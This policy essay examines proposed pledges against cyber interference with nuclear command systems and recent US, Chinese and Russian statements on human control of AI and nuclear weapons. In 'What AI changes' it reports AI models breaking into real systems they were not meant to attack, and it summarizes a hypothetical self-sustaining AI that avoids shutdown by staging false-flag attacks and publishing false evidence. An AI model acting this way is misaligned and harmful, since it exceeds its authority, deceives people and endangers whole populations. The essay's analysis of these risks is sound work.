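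The missile treaties came closer to a non-interference pledge. Beginning in 1972, they prohibited each side from interfering with the other's "national technical means of verification," chiefly the satellites used to check compliance. New START, the last of these treaties, expired in February 2026 without a successor, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes, and its ban lapsed too.

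These bans show that nuclear rivals can agree to leave each other's sensitive equipment alone, but they were easier to accept than the proposed pledge. A country that lost the pictures from a satellite would normally notice, even if it was unsure of the cause. More importantly, the bans protected a form of spying that both sides needed, whereas the broad version of the cyber pledge would prohibit a form of spying. The bans are therefore a better precedent for a promise not to attack early-warning systems than for a promise not to hack into them to spy.

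### Steps that need no partner

A state can reduce some of the danger whether or not others keep a pledge. Perkovich and Levite (2021), in *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War*, argue that China and the United States can each take such steps without waiting for the other.

Separating nuclear networks from conventional ones would make an attack on the conventional networks less likely to reach the nuclear ones. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer propose separation as an alternative to the pledge, but warn that removing every unintended connection would take sustained effort. Acton adds that even physical isolation is not a complete defense, and that every nuclear-armed state except Britain has missiles or aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, which link the two networks. Separation can also create a new problem if it leaves a few central hubs. *Cyber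 Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that highly centralized networks can encourage deliberate escalation, while entangled and complex ones raise the risk of inadvertent escalation. Separation is therefore most useful if the nuclear system has several independent parts, which makes it more expensive.

Internal approval rules would be much easier to adopt. Acton wants to leave decisions about operations against nuclear systems to the president. He also wants specialists in how foreign leaders think to help assess these operations, because cyber planners are generally not trained to predict an adversary's reaction. Under his proposal, planners would also give the president at least one option that leaves nuclear systems alone. Kier and colleagues propose that the five nuclear powers recognized by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty assure each other that only their heads of state or government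 could authorize such operations. Nobody could verify this either, but a country that adopted the rule would make fewer careless decisions even if its rivals did not adopt it. The rule would not stop a president who wanted to go ahead, or malware that spread by accident from a conventional target.

A state can also make intrusion less rewarding. Acton suggests that militaries consider no longer tracking their own mobile missiles once the missiles have dispersed, so that an intruder in the network could not find them. The United States already does something similar with its missile submarines, whose locations on patrol are known only to their crews.

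The measure NTI has promoted most actively is the fail-safe review, which looks for ways that nuclear weapons could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. In 2024 the United States completed its first in more than 30 years, according to NTI. A review can find weaknesses that matter whether a hacker or a faulty part exposes them, and the state does not have to show anyone the results. This secrecy makes reviews politically easy, but it also prevents other countries from knowing how thorough the reviews are.

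NTI has taken the idea of internal reviews to Beijing three times. A delegation of former American and Asian officials and experts discussed it there in October 2024, according to NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025). Nunn and Moniz led a second visit a year later, which included meetings with Chinese government officials. At the third, on November 9 and 10, 2026, American and Chinese experts worked on principles for conducting reviews and compared views on the risks from AI, NTI reports. It does not report any Chinese commitment to carry out a review. NTI (2026) has also suggested exploring a workshop with experts from China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States. Two years of talks have produced modest results, but the subject has at least kept Chinese experts involved, and a review does not require Beijing to disclose anything about its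 forces.

### What AI changes

AI is making intrusion faster and cheaper. Entering NC3 takes long preparation and rare expertise, which keeps the list of suspects short. If AI can do more of that work, more states and perhaps some nonstate groups could attempt it. In the invented example above, suppose that everyone else's intrusions rose from 20 to 80. The rival's share would then be 50 percent even if it ignored the pledge. Officials would have more reason to doubt that the rival was responsible, though AI would also make the rival's own intrusions cheaper.

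An intrusion might also happen without any government or group intending it. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, four cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and the models discounted signs that the systems were real. The cases did not involve nuclear networks, which are far better protected, but they show that an AI agent can attack a system nobody meant it to attack, and a pledge between governments would not prevent that.

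Strategists have long worried about catalytic war, in which a third party draws two nuclear powers into a conflict. In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (2026), nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda argues that the third party could be an AI that earns money to pay for its own computing and is therefore hard to shut down. If two nuclear powers were about to regulate the data centers it ran on, the AI might see a crisis between them as useful, and could stage a cyberattack on one that appeared to come from the other. It might not need to interfere with a nuclear system, because it could pose online as a trusted analyst of missile programs and, in a crisis, publish false evidence that one side had moved its warheads.

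Panda presents these as possibilities that deserve study, and each depends on assumptions about what such an AI would want and be able to do. His most persuasive point requires fewer assumptions. Even if a government correctly traced an intrusion to an AI, it might believe that its adversary was controlling the AI, so identifying the AI would settle very little.

Two participants in a long-running US–Chinese dialogue have proposed limits on using AI to attack nuclear command systems, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would let only humans initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would prohibit AI from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously, and he wants a military hotline for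 AI incidents. He adds that the two countries need a shared definition of "meaningful human control," or they could use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy.

These rules would be no easier to verify than the original pledge, since an intrusion looks much the same whether or not a person approved it. But governments would give up less by accepting them, because few leaders want a machine to start such an operation on its own. The rules would also give a government whose AI had done so a reason to admit it quickly, if it expected the other side to believe the explanation.

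## What have governments agreed so far?

The American, Russian and Chinese governments do not appear to have endorsed a pledge not to interfere with NC3. On November 16, 2024, in Lima, Peru, President Biden and President Xi agreed on a related principle about AI, stating that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. President Trump has since reached further understandings with Xi on AI and military crises. In November 2026, Trump, Xi and President Putin promised to talk about nuclear risks.

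### The Lima statement

In one sentence of a long summary of the meeting, the White House (2024) reported that Biden and Xi had agreed on the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." AI is mentioned only in the surrounding sentences. The account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, is more explicit. *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) says humans are to control the decision "instead of AI."

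Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before. Asked how imminent the danger was, he said he did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI, according to the White House's transcript. He was worried about the longer-term risk that two countries with large arsenals and advanced AI would be unable to agree on anything in either field, and he thought a simple principle was a good place to start. He also said that Trump, who was about to take office, had "obviously not" given any assurance that he would carry the agreement forward.

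In a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France had already made a broader commitment to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. The Biden administration put similar language in its Nuclear Posture Review that October. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, invited China and Russia to make the same commitment. A month before Lima, a presidential memorandum barred the use of AI to get around existing launch procedures, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*.

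About 60 countries, including the United States, had already endorsed a nonbinding "blueprint for action" at a summit on military AI in South Korea in September 2024. It contained the same clause about informing and executing nuclear decisions. China sent a delegation but did not endorse the document, and the organizers had not invited Russia. When a reporter in Lima asked what had changed in Beijing, Sullivan said he could not speak for the Chinese. He said only that the agreement had not existed when Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, a year earlier.

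China may have changed its position less than this suggests. The Seoul blueprint applied to the work that informs a nuclear decision, which would include early warning, whereas the Lima statement applied only to the decision itself. China could consistently reject the blueprint and accept the statement. The blueprint also covered many other military uses of AI, so China's objection may have had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

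### What human control leaves out

The Lima statement covers who decides to use nuclear weapons, but it does not prevent either country from using AI to process satellite data, judge whether a warning is real, plan strikes or rank the options for a president. The United States intends to use AI for some of this work. General Anthony Cotton, then the head of Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making in nuclear command but must never make the decisions.

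The statement also doesn't restrict hacking. Either country could plant code in the other's early-warning network without violating it, even if the code falsified the data. Hacking came up in Lima as a separate dispute, when Biden complained of Chinese cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure in the United States. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found that Beijing's account of the subject stayed close to its standard talking points.

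This omission matters because people need good information to make good decisions. In the Soviet false alarm of 1983, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the five missiles on his screen were not real. He reasoned that the United States would not begin a war with so few, and ground radar had not confirmed them. Having a person in control probably helped, but Petrov had reasons to doubt the computer, and someone trying to deceive him would have tried to remove those reasons. A president who retaliated against a convincing false attack would start a nuclear war by mistake, even with full control of the decision.

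Governments could use AI in ways that make such a mistake more likely without breaking the Lima statement. An officer who compares satellite and radar data may notice that something is wrong, but has less evidence to check if a program has already combined the data and reports only that an attack is under way. The Seoul wording would partly address this by keeping people involved in the assessment as well as the decision. But a hacker who altered the data before it reached those people could still deceive them.

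A non-interference pledge would address tampering by a foreign government, but a country that kept it could still let an unreliable AI launch its own weapons. The two commitments cover different dangers, so a government could accept either without the other.

### A first step or a cheap promise

Many early reactions to the Lima statement were favorable. GZERO Media called it a "big victory" for Biden after China had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks for months. The United States Institute of Peace counted it among the meeting's notable outcomes and wrote that China had never said such a thing before. New Hampshire Public Radio was favorable but more measured, headlining its report *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). The Lowy Institute considered the statement the one notable development in an American summary that otherwise largely repeated the previous year's. VOV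 World, a Vietnamese broadcaster, reported that it was unclear whether further talks or action would follow.

The statement also arguably demanded little of either country. By Sullivan's own account, neither was about to give AI the decision, so neither had to change its plans. The published texts do not define human control, so a president who approved a computer's recommendation in ten seconds would seem to satisfy them. Nobody could check compliance from outside either, a problem that a non-interference pledge shares.

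But the promise was probably at least a small concession by Beijing, since the United States needed months to obtain it. China tends to be wary of nuclear commitments that Washington proposes, yet Xi made this one publicly. Chinese officers who oppose automating a launch can now cite him, which may be useful if a future crisis makes automation tempting. This benefit is real but small, and the promise is little evidence that China would accept a pledge on hacking, which would require both countries to give up something they may already be doing.

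### Trump and Xi in September 2026

Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25, 2026. The United States and China set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American text calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, which is Trump's preferred term according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" but is otherwise much the same on this point.

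Neither government's wording defines an incident. If an AI agent broke into a military network without orders, the channel would be an obvious place for its owner to admit it. A break-in by human hackers might not qualify, although it could be just as alarming. It would help if the two sides agreed on a definition before they needed the channel.

The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible." The memorandum could matter more for NC3, because it would give officers who found suspicious code during a confrontation an agreed way to ask about it. But the Chinese summary was "light on details," according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on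 working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability between the two countries more durable.

China cut off high-level military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and agreed to resume them only in November 2023. A memorandum would be most valuable in a crisis over Taiwan, when China has also been most inclined to stop talking, so it would need to include a commitment to keep communication lines open when relations are bad.

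### The Shenzhen declaration

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, China, on November 19, 2026, and issued a joint declaration. Xinhua published it as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), and the White House published it as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The declaration contains a general commitment to strategic stability, followed by four short points. Three concern reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, and the immunity of state officials from international courts. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

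The declaration does not mention cyberattacks, NC3, AI or human control of nuclear weapons. The omission of human control is a little surprising, because Xi had already accepted the principle in Lima and official Russian policy reserves the decision on nuclear use for the president. Including it would have required few concessions from the three leaders and would have brought Russia into the commitment.

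In 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on the sentence about nuclear war, and the leaders of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council repeated it in January 2022. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) points out that Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days after the 2022 statement and began hinting at nuclear use. In that statement, each of the five countries also said it intended to strengthen its measures against unauthorized or unintended use of nuclear weapons, which bears on NC3. The Shenzhen declaration has nothing similar.

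The promise of a dialogue is new, but Croucher notes it has no date, venue or agenda. Putin acknowledged afterward that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, welcomed the words about nuclear war but said disarmament diplomacy also needed action. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, did say the three countries would keep coordinating at working level.

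If the dialogue takes place, it would bring together the three countries that Danzig and Malcomson wanted to include in a pledge. NC3 would fit the dialogue's subject well, though it may not come up. China refuses to negotiate three-way reductions with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs, but that objection does not apply to a promise about hacking, which would not require anyone to count or give up warheads. With New START gone, the Americans and Russians also have fewer established occasions to discuss such things.

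### Bessent's account

Trump and Xi also met separately in Shenzhen. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing it in more than one way. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes." He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions," and later again referred to "major" operations.

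The first version is much broader than the others. If a military's AI agent, without asking anyone, entered a foreign nuclear network to copy files, this would violate a rule that covered any military decision. It might not violate a rule about major operations, because militaries do not usually regard spying as one. Both rules might leave out an agent that belonged to a civilian intelligence agency. Any reading would cover a nuclear strike.

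Bessent also said "involved," a weaker word than the "control" that Biden and Xi used. Someone who approves a target list without examining it is involved in the decision but arguably does not control it.

The published Chinese account does not confirm his description. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control." His statement could cover military decisions but does not mention them, and Xinhua presents it as Xi's view rather than as something the two men agreed. Trump himself said only that they both thought guardrails for AI were good, Reuters reported. Udinmwen noted a week later, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), that neither government had explained how the agreement would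 work.

Bessent's account is therefore evidence that the Trump administration wants to be seen supporting the principle, and weaker evidence of what China has accepted. If he is right, the two countries have extended the idea behind the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to other military action. They could put this in writing in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami.

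### Warnings instead of promises

The United States and Russia have said more about how they might respond to an attack on their own NC3 than about refraining from attacks on other countries' systems. The first Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review reserved nuclear weapons for "extreme circumstances" but said these could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks." Its examples included attacks on American or allied nuclear forces, their command and control, and their warning systems. It did not specify the means of attack, so a cyberattack could qualify.

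The Biden administration's 2022 review left out those examples. It said that nuclear weapons were also meant to deter a "narrow range" of non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects, but not whether these included attacks on NC3. This made the threat vaguer but did not withdraw it.

Russia's position is closer to the American one of 2018. Putin approved a revised statement of nuclear policy on November 19, 2024, three days after the Lima meeting. Like the 2020 version, it allows for nuclear use if an adversary's action against critical government or military facilities threatens to disrupt Russia's nuclear response. The wording is broad enough to include cyberattacks, though it does not name them, and NC3 is an obvious example of such a facility.

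China promises not to use nuclear weapons first at any time or under any circumstances. Taken literally, this rules out a nuclear response even to a cyberattack that crippled Chinese NC3, unless a nuclear attack had also occurred. China has made no official exception, though some Chinese strategists have debated whether there should be one for non-nuclear attacks on the country's nuclear forces. American officials have long questioned whether the promise would hold in a war.

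A government that makes a threat has the advantage of leaving its own hackers free to act. But the American and Russian policies concern attacks, not spying, and a victim may be unable to tell the two apart in time. A policy meant to discourage attacks on NC3 could then lead the victim to threaten nuclear use over a program that only copies files. A government could combine the threat with a pledge, as NTI's exception for severe damage to NC3 would allow.

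Governments have also made general promises about cyberspace. In 2015 Russia and China pledged not to carry out cyberattacks on each other, but the pledge does not single out nuclear systems. That same year the UN General Assembly endorsed voluntary norms, one of which discourages states from using cyber operations to damage another country's critical infrastructure. That norm mainly concerns systems that serve the public, such as power grids. A government could argue that it covers the civilian electricity supply to a nuclear command post, but would find it harder to argue that it covers the command post itself.
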